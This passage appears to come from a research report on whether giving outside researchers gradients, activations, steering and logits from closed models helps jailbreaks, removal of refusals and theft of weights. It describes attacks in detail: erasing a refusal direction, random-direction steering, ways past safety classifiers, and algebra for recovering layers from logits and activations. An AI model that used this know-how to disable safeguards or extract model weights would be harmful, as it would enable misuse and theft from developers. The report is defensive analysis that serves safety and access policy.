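A researcher can use the main model's gradients to calculate how its activations change with the input. How the classifier's score changes with those activations depends on the classifier's own weights, which the developer can keep private. The researcher would therefore have part of the information needed to predict the score, whereas with a classifier that reads only text they would have none. How much this would help against OpenAI's system is unknown.

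The way a developer sets up research access may matter more than the gradients. A developer could turn off its classifiers during research sessions so that they don't interrupt experiments. A researcher would then need only to get past the main model's refusals to obtain harmful answers, and ordinary jailbreaks might be enough. If so, removing the classifiers would account for most of the uplift, whether or not the researcher had gradients. The institute warns in its trends report that interfaces without certain safeguards can create additional vulnerabilities.

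If a researcher uses gradients to find a jailbreak that works on the public service, people without special access can use it too, because it is just text or an image. A careless researcher could publish it, or someone who stole the researcher's files could spread it deliberately. The developer may be able to block the jailbreak on its own servers, but only after learning about it.

### The same access in testers' hands

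Developers need to find jailbreaks before attackers do, and an access policy that hinders attackers can also hinder testers. Nasr and colleagues found that defences which looked almost perfect against old attacks failed against new ones. A developer that tested only with old attacks would have believed its safeguards worked.

Gradient-based searches also find a different kind of failure. According to Casper and colleagues, query-only methods often produce attacks in ordinary language, while gradient-guided methods are the best at producing strings that look like nonsense to people. A person writing prompts by hand would be unlikely to find those strings. An attacker with one working jailbreak gains little from a second that does the same thing, but a tester wants to find both so the developer can fix them. Gradients could therefore be more valuable to testers than to attackers, even when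 they don't raise the best success rate.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the UK institute received unreleased safeguards, versions of OpenAI's models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also exempted the testers from account bans. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to fix its products, change its enforcement and train its classifiers further. By the end, finding a universal attack that evaded the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned.

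In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic says it gave British and American government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores and to models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. The testers found several ways past the classifiers, including falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the content. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that attack. Anthropic says the deeper access helped testers find more sophisticated weaknesses.

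Both companies have an interest in presenting the work as a success, although the fixes they describe are specific. Neither lists gradients or activations among what it provided, so their accounts support giving testers more than ordinary access but are not direct evidence that gradients help.

Safeguard testers and interpretability researchers can need different things. Testers benefited from classifier scores and the monitors' reasoning, which would be especially useful to someone trying to evade those safeguards. An interpretability researcher studying how the main model represents truth, for example, needs neither. A developer could give that researcher gradients from the main model without exposing the scores or gradients of its separate classifiers.

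## Can steering switch off a served model's refusals?

Gradients help someone search for an input that gets past a model's refusals. Steering needs no such search because it changes the activations directly while the model runs. In most of the open-weight models researchers have tested, a single such change removes most refusals. It is unknown whether this is also true of the strongest closed models, since outsiders can rarely change their activations.

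### One direction in the activations

An activation is a list of numbers that researchers can treat as a point in space, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. Suppose a layer held only two numbers and a request produced the activation (3, 4). If the direction linked to refusal were (1, 0), the activation's component along it would be 3. Erasing that component would leave (0, 4), while adding 5 units of the direction to the original activation would give (8, 4). Real models use thousands of numbers at each position in the text, but the arithmetic is the same.

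Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. In each one they found a single direction that separated the activations for harmful requests from those for harmless ones. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. After the researchers erased the direction, the models mostly stopped refusing and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

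They also measured success on a separate set of 159 harmful requests and compared it with that of jailbreaks that change only the text. For this test they edited the weights so the model could no longer use the direction, which they show is mathematically equivalent to erasing it from the activations. The figures are percentages of requests that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Direction erased | Direction erased, no system prompt |
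|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 34.5 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 28.0 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 36.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.5 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 83.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 54.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

For the two smaller Qwen models, erasing the direction worked about as often as the best text attack. For Qwen 72B, it worked 23.5 percentage points more often than the best text attack tested, although the study did not run its strongest text attack on that model. The advantage in effort was larger, because one edit worked across all requests, while the strongest text attack had to build a new string for each one.

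The Llama 2 results depended heavily on the system prompt. Erasing the direction succeeded most of the time without Meta's default prompt, which includes explicit safety instructions, but did worse than the best text attack when that prompt was used. Further tests suggested that the prompt's wording did not fully explain the difference. Someone who holds the weights can delete the system prompt, but a developer that hosts the model can keep it in place. That might make steering less effective on some models, though the system prompt made little difference on Qwen.

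Erasing the refusal direction did little damage to the models' performance, whereas some jailbreak prompts make a model's answers worse, which limits their value to an attacker. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B fell from 79.9% to 79.8% and Qwen 72B from 77.2% to 76.5%. Only TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, showed a consistent drop, of 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues suggest that these scores fell because the test's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes come close to topics that models refuse. They estimate that altering a 70-billion-weight model costs under $5 in computing.

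### Is there really only one direction?

Arditi and colleagues described their result as evidence that such a direction exists, not as a full account of refusal. They noted that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

Later work found a more complicated structure. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in several languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. In their experiments, a jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model's activations still marked the request as harmful.

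*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were unsafe, vague, or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety refusals were more like one another than like the rest. But steering along any of them had much the same effect, moving the model along a single trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. When the researchers erased directions, several components of refusal remained.

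These results suggest that erasing one direction won't always remove every refusal. That should reassure developers only a little, because someone with broad write access can make more than one change. Zhao and colleagues' result is more encouraging because, if the harmfulness signal survives when refusal is suppressed, a monitor that reads this signal might still flag the request.

### Why write access gets past training

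Safety training adjusts a model's weights so that harmful requests lead to activations that produce a refusal. A jailbreak works through the prompt, so its wording has to make the trained weights compute different activations. Steering can overwrite the activations after the weights have computed them, whatever the prompt was.

The toy network shows the difference. Suppose x1 measures how harmful a request is, x2 depends on its wording, and the model refuses whenever the hidden unit is above 1. For a request with x1 = 2, the hidden unit is

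h = 3·2 − x2 = 6 − x2

so the attacker needs wording that raises x2 to at least 5. If no wording gets x2 above 3, the hidden unit never falls below 3, and the model always refuses. Someone who can write to the hidden unit sets it to 0 and gets an answer every time.

Jailbreak prompts seem to act on the same internal signal through the input text. Arditi and colleagues found that a nonsense string that jailbroke Qwen 1.8B suppressed the refusal direction to roughly the level seen with harmless requests, while a random string of the same length did not. They tested only one such string on one model, so this mechanism is plausible but not established.

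Steering does not affect safeguards outside the model, such as input and output filters, so a harmful answer from a steered model would still have to pass the output filter. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) notes that a direction that makes a model safer may make it less safe with the sign reversed, and therefore recommends checks on the model's answers. Classifiers that read the main model's activations are more vulnerable, because steering could change their output if they read the activations after the researcher has changed them.

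As with jailbreaks, the risk depends largely on whether the developer keeps its filters on during research sessions. If it does, a researcher with write access might make the model produce many harmful answers but never receive them.

Nearly all the evidence on steering and refusal comes from open-weight models. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to proprietary or larger models. The models they tested are more than two years old, and developers may since have trained refusals that are harder to isolate. But no published experiment shows that a frontier model's refusals would survive steering.

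### Weakening refusals by accident

A researcher could also weaken refusals by mistake. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested this on open-weight models with 3 billion to 70 billion weights, using 100 harmful requests that the models always refused without steering. They steered along random directions and along features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into many components, which researchers then label with concepts.

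Steering in random directions raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Averaged over all 100 requests, the rate was 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. Steering Llama with labelled features also gave 4.6%. At the strength used in this test, Llama's MMLU score fell by less than 1%, so the steering had not simply broken the model. Another language model judged the answers and counted nonsense as safe. When people checked the answers it had marked harmful, they agreed on 94%.

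The averages hide large differences between subjects. Llama answered 13% of the requests about fraud and deception under random steering, but only 0.1% of those about sexual content or economic harm. An occasional accident can also become a reliable method for someone who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, 50 random changes would give a chance of at least one harmful answer of

1 − (1 − 0.046)^50 ≈ 0.91

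at the average rate, but only about 5% at a rate of 0.1%. Korznikov and colleagues went further and combined random directions into a single change that worked on requests it had not been built for. This took no weights, gradients or logits, only the ability to steer and see the answers. In the first version of the paper, the combined changes produced about four times as many harmful answers as random ones on average, though they did worse than random on one model.

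The researchers also tried a company's public steering service, which ran Llama 3.1 8B. They amplified a feature labelled "brand identity" and asked for a scam email. The response began with a refusal, but the model then wrote the email. A few examples are not enough to estimate a success rate, but they are the closest evidence on steering a hosted model, even though this model was open-weight.

Two other teams found similar side effects in 2026. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as openness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreak prompts, it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50. Steering towards sycophancy generally made the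 models less safe, while steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them safer, which would have been hard to guess from the trait names.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering with directions learned from harmless data, such as those meant to make a model format its answers as structured data, weakened refusals in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma. When this steering was combined with jailbreaks that adapt to the model, the attack success rate reached up to 99%, though the jailbreaks account for part of that figure.

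These studies agree about the effect but not about its cause. Li and colleagues attribute it to overlap with the refusal direction. In five of their six models, the overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in how much steering changed the success of one jailbreak, but in the smallest model it explained almost none. Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between the refusal direction and the harmful features they had identified.

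Both could be right, because they used different kinds of direction. Li and colleagues built theirs from contrasts between behaviours, which can easily include part of the refusal direction. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions almost never does, since it typically overlaps any fixed direction by about 1/√4096, or 1/64, on a scale where 1 means identical. Something other than overlap must therefore explain most of the failures under random steering.

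Accidentally weakening a model's refusals would do little harm in most interpretability work, because someone also has to send the model a harmful request. A researcher studying how a model represents grammar wouldn't send one. The danger is greater if other people use the steered model or if it operates software tools.

### Why a block-list would miss most dangerous features

Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that it wouldn't work well for a developer to let researchers steer only with labelled features and block the dangerous ones. Of the 1,000 features they tested on Llama, 817 produced a harmful answer to at least one of the 100 requests, and 353 did so for at least five.

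A list that blocked only those 353 would leave available 464 features that had worked at least once. A stricter list that blocked all 817 would leave researchers with 183 features, each tested on only 100 requests. A feature that worked on one request was usually little more likely than average to work on another, so passing a test on one set of requests is weak evidence that a feature would pass on the next.

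The labels don't help either, because the most effective features had names such as "providing a list of options" and "modal auxiliary verbs expressing possibility", which a reviewer would have no reason to reject. If the service accepted arbitrary directions from researchers, a list of features wouldn't cover them.

A developer could also reject any steering direction that overlaps with the refusal direction. This would catch the most obvious way to remove refusals, and probably many of the harmful trait directions that Li and colleagues found. It would miss the features that Korznikov and colleagues found, which barely overlap with that direction. A block-list can prevent some accidents, but relying on it to stop a determined person would be a mistake. Checking the model's answers is more reliable because it doesn't require predicting which changes will cause trouble.

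### Fine-tuning is already on sale

Some developers of closed models already sell fine-tuning as a service. Arditi and colleagues call it well known that training on harmful examples undoes a model's safeguards with little loss of ability. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken those safeguards. These developers have therefore already accepted the risk that paying customers may weaken safeguards by accident.

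A customer who wants to fine-tune away refusals normally has to upload examples of harmful requests with answers, and the developer can read them and reject the job. A steering direction is a list of numbers, so the developer can't screen it by reading it. But steering lasts only as long as the service applies it, while a fine-tuned model remains available until someone deletes it.

If a developer sells fine-tuning of its most capable model, letting a vetted researcher steer that model probably adds little to the risk that someone will switch off its refusals. This argument is weaker if the developer sells fine-tuning only for smaller or older models, because customers then can't alter the model the researcher wants to study.

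Testers also alter models to see whether a refusal is hiding a dangerous ability. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) proposes using such changes to assess important models before release. A ban on write access would therefore also prevent a useful safety test.

### Training models to resist

Developers have tried to train refusals that survive changes to the model, with poor results so far. *Model Tampering Attacks* reports that even defences designed to resist tampering "can be easily undone", and cites separate work by Qi and colleagues (2024) that showed the same. Work on better defences was still under way.

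That failure may overstate the problem for a hosted model. Tampering in this research includes retraining the weights, and someone who holds the weights can keep retraining until a defence fails. A researcher who can only steer through a service has fewer options, and the developer monitors their work. A defence that fails against retraining might still slow this researcher, but the published results don't establish how much.

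A defence can also work by making the altered model useless. To detect this, testers have to measure harmful answers and general ability together, as *TamperBench* (2026) does. It found that when tampering cut a model's score on a hard general-knowledge test by at least 10%, scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. One good ability test therefore fairly indicates whether an attacker has a working model or a damaged one.

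Defences against accidental weakening have done better. Li and colleagues removed the part of each steering direction that overlapped with refusal, and this consistently reduced the effect on safety. A service could do the same automatically to every direction a researcher submits. This would do more to prevent accidents than to stop hostile researchers, who could look for directions that don't overlap. For future work, Korznikov and colleagues suggest training models to withstand steering and checking directions automatically before use, but they report no tests of either.

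## Can activations and gradients reveal a model's architecture and weights?

Jailbreaking or steering a closed model still requires the developer's servers, which someone with a copy of the weights wouldn't need. An outsider who sees a model's internal numbers might try to calculate the weights from them, which took two readings in the toy network.

An outsider could learn a model's architecture, such as the number of layers and the length of the lists of numbers that pass between them. They could also copy the weights of a single layer, or recover every weight, which would amount to stealing the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attack on commercial language models. The attack recovered only the last layer, and it relied entirely on scores that customers could get through an API, not on activations or gradients.

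### Why logits reveal a model's width

A model's width is the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each position in the text. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list, its final hidden state, by a table of weights to get one logit per token. Call the table W:

logits = W · (final hidden state)

A language model's vocabulary is much larger than its width. LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Its 32,000 logits are all combinations of the same 4,096 numbers, so they can't vary freely.

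A model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens shows the effect. The table gives each token's two weights and its logit for each of three prompts, whose final hidden states are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 3).

| Token | Weights in W | Logit for prompt 1 | Logit for prompt 2 | Logit for prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
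| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can check that the third column equals 1.4 times the first plus 0.2 times the second. The column from any further prompt would also be a mixture of the first two, because the hidden state has only two numbers. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a mixture of the others. Here it stays at 2 however many prompts the outsider tries, which reveals the width of the hidden state.

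The rank cannot exceed the width, and it equals the width if the prompts produce varied enough hidden states and no column of W is a mixture of the others. In practice, rounding errors make nearly every column look slightly independent, so Carlini and colleagues measured how much each extra dimension contributed and looked for a sudden drop. On five of six open models, with widths from 1,600 to 8,192, their estimate was exact or off by one. On GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively used only 757 dimensions at its normal precision.

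### Why the last layer comes back scrambled

The same logits could have come from a different W. Suppose someone doubled the first weight of every token and halved the first number of every hidden state. For token D on the first prompt, the weights would be (4, −1) and the hidden state (0.5, 2), and the logit would still be 0. More generally, for any invertible matrix G, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo,

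W · (hidden state) = (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · hidden state)

An outsider with only the logits therefore recovers W · G without knowing G. Carlini and colleagues prove that logits alone can't determine G for a transformer, because changes to the earlier layers could compensate for a different W. For LLaMA 7B, G contains about 16.8 million unknown numbers, while W contains 131 million numbers.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that modern transformers rescale the final hidden state to a fixed length. This rescaling rules out most choices of G and leaves mainly an unknown rotation. Carlini and colleagues had shown that recovery up to a rotation was possible, but had no efficient method.

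Even an exact copy of W would contain only about 2% of the weights in LLaMA 7B and 0.4% of those in LLaMA 65B.

### What the attack cost on commercial models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned every logit. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens (logit bias). The researchers could combine these features to reconstruct the full list of logits, up to a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models.

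| OpenAI model | Width | Cost to find the width | Cost to extract the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage. The result closely matched the real weights after they corrected for G, but they needed the real weights to work out G. An attacker without those weights would have had only the scrambled version.

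Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness, which they describe in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would push the estimate up. From that width they inferred that the model had roughly 7 billion weights, though the total could be much higher if it was a mixture of experts, in which only some parts of the model process each token. OpenAI has not published figures that confirm either guess.

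Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues don't say exactly what each company changed. They suggested, among other defenses, banning requests that use both logit bias and log-probabilities, since the attack costs about ten times as much without the combination. Finlayson and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't feel obliged to prevent such attacks, because customers could use the same method to detect that a provider had quietly updated its model, and knowing a model's width doesn't help a competitor improve its own model.

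Some APIs have continued to return scores. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that real APIs expose enough logits to leak hidden information, and that 20 logits were enough in some tests. The tests examined what could be inferred from the logits, not whether weights could be recovered, so they don't show whether the 2024 attack still works.

Giving a researcher full logits therefore recreates a risk that OpenAI and Google accepted from every customer until 2024. This access adds risk only to the extent that full logits reveal more than the public API returns now.

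### How activations make the algebra easier

A researcher who can read raw activations can find the model's width without an attack, by counting the numbers in an activation vector. If the service offers activations from every layer, they can count the layers too. Anyone with this access could see the widths that OpenAI wanted to keep secret.

Activations also remove the uncertainty about G. In the four-token example, a researcher who sees the hidden states (1, 2) and (3, 1) along with the logits can write two equations for the weights of token D, here called p and q:

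p + 2q = 0

3p + q = 5

The solution is p = 2 and q = −1, the true weights. The same two prompts give the weights of the other three tokens, so the researcher has an exact copy of the last layer.

The embedding table, the model's first table of weights, is even easier to copy. Each row is one token's embedding, so someone who can read the input embeddings of all 32,000 tokens in LLaMA 7B has copied the table without doing any algebra. Charnock and colleagues classify access to input embeddings as grey-box.

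The equations work for any linear layer, which only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Each output number depends on one row of weights. If the layer has 4,096 inputs, each row has 4,096 unknown weights, and each pair of input and output lists gives one equation per row. The same 4,096 pairs therefore determine every row, as long as no input list is a weighted sum of the others. A layer that also adds a constant, called a bias, to each output needs 4,097 pairs.

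Recovering a layer's weights from its activations can take little data. A linear layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and the 4,096 input-output pairs needed to solve for them would take up about 67 megabytes at two bytes per number. A model computes a separate pair for each token, so one long document could supply thousands of them. Limiting the number of requests would not protect the layer unless the developer also limited how much each request returned.

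In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on text classifiers that added a private final layer to BERT, a language model whose weights are public. They computed the private layer's inputs by running BERT themselves and got its outputs, as log-probabilities, from the classifier's API. When the developer had left BERT unchanged, their copy of the classifier agreed with the original on every test input. For the larger version of BERT, whose width is 768, they needed at most 1,536 queries.

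When the developer had trained BERT further, the calculated inputs were only approximate and the copies were less accurate. Agreement still reached 82% in some cases, with far fewer queries than methods that train a copy from scratch need. A researcher with activation access would not need to approximate the inputs, because the service would return the real ones.

However, the private layer was tiny, with 768 inputs and two or three outputs, so it had at most 2,304 weights and three biases.

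### What stops the algebra

Most of the steps between two activation readings in a transformer are not linear. In the toy network, inputs of 1 and 4 give a total of −1, which the hidden unit replaces with 0. An outsider who reads 0 learns only that the total was zero or less, which gives an inequality instead of an equation. A transformer's per-position network has a non-linear step between two linear ones, so the linear method fails if a researcher sees only what enters and leaves the whole network.

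If the service also shows the values on both sides of the non-linear step, the researcher can solve for the weights of each linear step separately. A service that offered readings only from the residual stream would expose much less of the weights than one that offered readings at every step. In principle, someone with precise readings around every linear step could recover a whole model layer by layer. They would need at least as many output numbers as there are weights, or about 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion two-byte weights. This is a calculation, and no one has reported such a recovery for a frontier model.

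Hiding an intermediate value also leaves several sets of weights possible. The toy network's weights are 3, −1 and 2, but weights of 6, −2 and 1 would give the same output for every input. Only a reading of the hidden unit could distinguish the two sets.

Rounding distorts the calculated weights most when the inputs are similar. Suppose an outsider reads the toy network's hidden unit for inputs of (1, 1) and (1.01, 1). The exact readings are 2 and 2.03, which give the correct weights of 3 and −1. If the service rounds to one decimal place, both readings are 2.0 and the outsider calculates weights of 0 and 2. The same rounding makes no difference with the more varied inputs used earlier, (2, 1) and (1, 1). Adding random noise has a similar effect to rounding, although someone who can collect many readings may be able to average it out.

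Mixture-of-experts models add another obstacle because they send each token to a few of many small networks, called experts, so readings from different tokens can belong to different sets of weights. If a layer had 64 experts with 4,096 inputs each, and each token went to one expert, the researcher would need at least 64 × 4,096 = 262,144 pairs instead of 4,096. They would also need to know which expert handled each token, which a service might not reveal.

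### How gradients reveal weights

For a model that is completely linear, a single gradient is enough. If

f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2

then the gradient with respect to the input is (w1, w2), whatever the input was, so the gradient is the list of weights.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the kind used in the toy network. Such a network behaves like a linear model as long as the same units stay on. When a small change in the input switches one unit on or off, the gradient changes abruptly by exactly that unit's contribution.

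Adding a second hidden unit to the toy network shows how this works:

y = 2·max(0, 3·x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1)

At input (2, 1), only the first unit is on, and the gradient is (6, −2). At (1, 2), both units are on, and the gradient is (5, −1). The difference, (−1, 1), gives the second unit's weights. The first unit's contribution of (6, −2) reveals the products 2 × 3 and 2 × (−1), but not the separate values 2, 3 and −1. A thief doesn't need the separate values, because any network with the same products gives the same outputs.

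Recovering a network's weights takes fewer gradients than ordinary outputs, and the difference grows with the number of inputs. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights. An outsider would need at least 78,500 ordinary outputs to recover them, because each output is a single number. Each gradient contains 784 numbers, so the minimum is 101 gradients. Milli and colleagues proved that their method comes close to this minimum. The number of queries it needs is proportional to the number of hidden units times the logarithm of that number.

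The proof requires the hidden units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so the network can't have more hidden units than inputs, but the per-position networks in transformers usually have several times more. The proof also covers only a network with one hidden layer and a single output, whereas a frontier model has many layers and includes attention.

Milli and colleagues also trained new image classifiers to match a target model's outputs and gradients, and measured their accuracy without checking whether they had the same weights as the target. On handwritten digits, a copy of a small network reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 ordinary outputs. On small colour photographs, copying the same kind of network took 100 gradients instead of 10,000 outputs. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy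 only about tenfold. Averaging each gradient with those of nearby inputs, as some explanation tools do, made almost no difference to the copying.

### From small networks to transformers

Later attacks recovered deeper ReLU networks without being given gradients, which the attackers estimated by nudging the inputs. According to Carlini and colleagues, these attacks don't scale to commercial language models for five reasons:

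- Language models accept tokens, which can't change slightly.
- They use smoother functions than ReLU.
- They include attention and other components that the attacks can't handle.
- They are orders of magnitude larger than the networks that people have extracted.
- Their APIs return numbers with limited precision.

Internal access could remove the obstacles created by tokens and low precision, but the other three would remain. A researcher with write access can change activations by tiny amounts, and a gradient gives the slopes directly. A research service might also return more precise numbers than the public API.

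Recent work has made smoother functions less of an obstacle. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026), Hasan and Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology attacked the per-position networks of small transformers that classify images. A smooth function has no sudden switch to detect, but its slope keeps changing in a way that depends on the hidden units' weights. The attacker measures this change by feeding in many slightly different inputs.

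Hasan and Vassilev used 8,193 queries to recover the directions of the hidden units' weights. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average match was 0.92 for one smooth function and 0.94 for another, while two random directions in a space of the same size would typically match by about 0.125. They then fixed the recovered directions and used further queries to fit the remaining weights. When they put the resulting copy into the original classifier, the modified classifier gave the same top answer as the original for more than 92% of images, and accuracy fell by at most 1.24 percentage points.

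The attack required knowing the architecture, including the number of hidden units, and being able to feed any list of numbers into one chosen network and read its exact output. Chatbot customers can't do this, but a research service might allow it if researchers could replace the activations entering a layer and read what came out. Read access alone would not be enough, because researchers couldn't choose the numbers entering the layer.

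The number of queries also grows quickly with d, the width of the network's input. Hasan and Vassilev's method needs 2d² + 1 queries for each starting point. Their figure of 8,193 implies a width of 64, and a width of 4,096 would require about 33.6 million queries. Gradients should reduce this number, because each one gives the slopes for all the inputs at once, but Hasan and Vassilev's attacker had no gradients, and this reduction remains untested.

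Work on attention is at an earlier stage. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) studies attention as a problem in learning theory and covers only this type of component, not a full commercial model.

Extracting many layers is much harder than extracting one, partly because errors in the early layers spoil the later ones. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) found this with an attack that measured a device's power use rather than the model's activations or gradients. The number of measurements needed seemed to grow exponentially with the number of layers, and with realistic noise the attack failed at the first layer. The paper concluded that such methods are unlikely to scale to large modern models. Direct activation readings could avoid much of this problem, because the researcher would see each layer's real inputs instead of calculating them from the layers already recovered.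 Activations are therefore potentially more useful than gradients for recovering a deep model, although extraction research has concentrated on gradients and outputs.

### How much anyone has recovered

The table lists the largest clear demonstrations among these works. "Exact" means up to changes that leave the model's behaviour the same.

| What the attackers recovered | Largest target | Access they used |
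|---|---|---|
| Width | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models | Log-probabilities and logit bias |
| Last layer, scrambled by an unknown matrix | babbage (width 2,048) among commercial models, LLaMA 65B (width 8,192) among open ones | Log-probabilities and logit bias for babbage, full logits for LLaMA |
| Private classification layer, exact | 768 inputs, on top of public BERT | Log-probabilities, with layer inputs computed from BERT |
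| One inner network, approximate | Image transformer of width 64 | Chosen inputs to the network and its raw outputs |
| Whole network, exact | Small ReLU networks | Chosen inputs with precise outputs or gradients |

None of these attacks recovered a whole language model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack past the last layer. They give a ReLU network with three layers and 100 neurons as an example of the kind of model that had been fully extracted. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) ranks recovering weights and architecture among the most technically challenging forms of model theft.

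### Does the evidence support warnings about weight theft?

In their paper on access for evaluators, Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients make it easier to reverse engineer a model. They say access to them could let evaluators recover internal parameters (citing Milli and colleagues), embedding layers (citing Carlini and colleagues) "or even weights" (citing Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues).

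The cited results don't form the sequence of increasingly serious thefts that the wording suggests. Parameters and weights are nearly the same thing, and the paper cited for "even weights" recovered only a small classification layer on top of a public model. Milli and colleagues showed that gradients can reveal all the weights of a network, but only for one with a single hidden layer. Their experiments on larger networks copied behaviour rather than weights.

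Carlini and colleagues' result is the most relevant to commercial models, but their attack used only the access ordinary customers had in early 2024, not activations or gradients. It supports the warning only indirectly, because a researcher with activations could recover the same weights more easily, and not just up to an unknown matrix.

Charnock and colleagues' general point is still correct, because raw activations expose the model's width and can expose individual layers exactly, as the four-token example shows. A developer that returned precise values before and after every linear step would give away the information needed to rebuild the model. But the work Charnock and colleagues cite doesn't show that a researcher with ordinary interpretability access, such as residual-stream readings on a limited set of texts, could recover a frontier model's weights.

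They also say that developers can reduce the risk by offering access through an API, which keeps the weights on their servers. That would have prevented the LLaMA leak, but it doesn't stop attackers from calculating weights, since the attacks on OpenAI's models also went through an API.

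## Do internal signals make it easier to copy a model's abilities?

A competitor doesn't need a closed model's exact weights if it can train its own model to behave the same way. In this kind of training, called distillation, someone runs prompts through a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to imitate the results. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. They worry that giving outsiders access to activations might let a rival copy more from each prompt than it could from text.

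### What the student learns to match

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from its target. The target can be the teacher's text, logits or hidden states.

With text, the loss for each token is

loss = −log(the student's probability for the token the teacher wrote)

In the earlier three-token example, the teacher's probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and an untrained student gives each token 1/3. If the teacher writes the first token, the student's loss is −ln(1/3), or about 1.10, and training raises its probability for that token. Nothing in the text shows that the second token was nearly three times as likely as the third. An outsider could estimate the probabilities by sending the same prompt many times, but it would take roughly 820 answers to estimate the 0.09 with a standard error of one percentage point.

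A single reading of the logits gives all three probabilities at once. The usual loss for logits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = sum over all tokens of (teacher's probability) × log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

This is about 0.27 for the untrained student and reaches zero only when all three probabilities match. For this reason, *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) describes logits as a richer signal than the teacher's written tokens. According to *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026), distillation from logits typically beats ordinary fine-tuning on many tasks.

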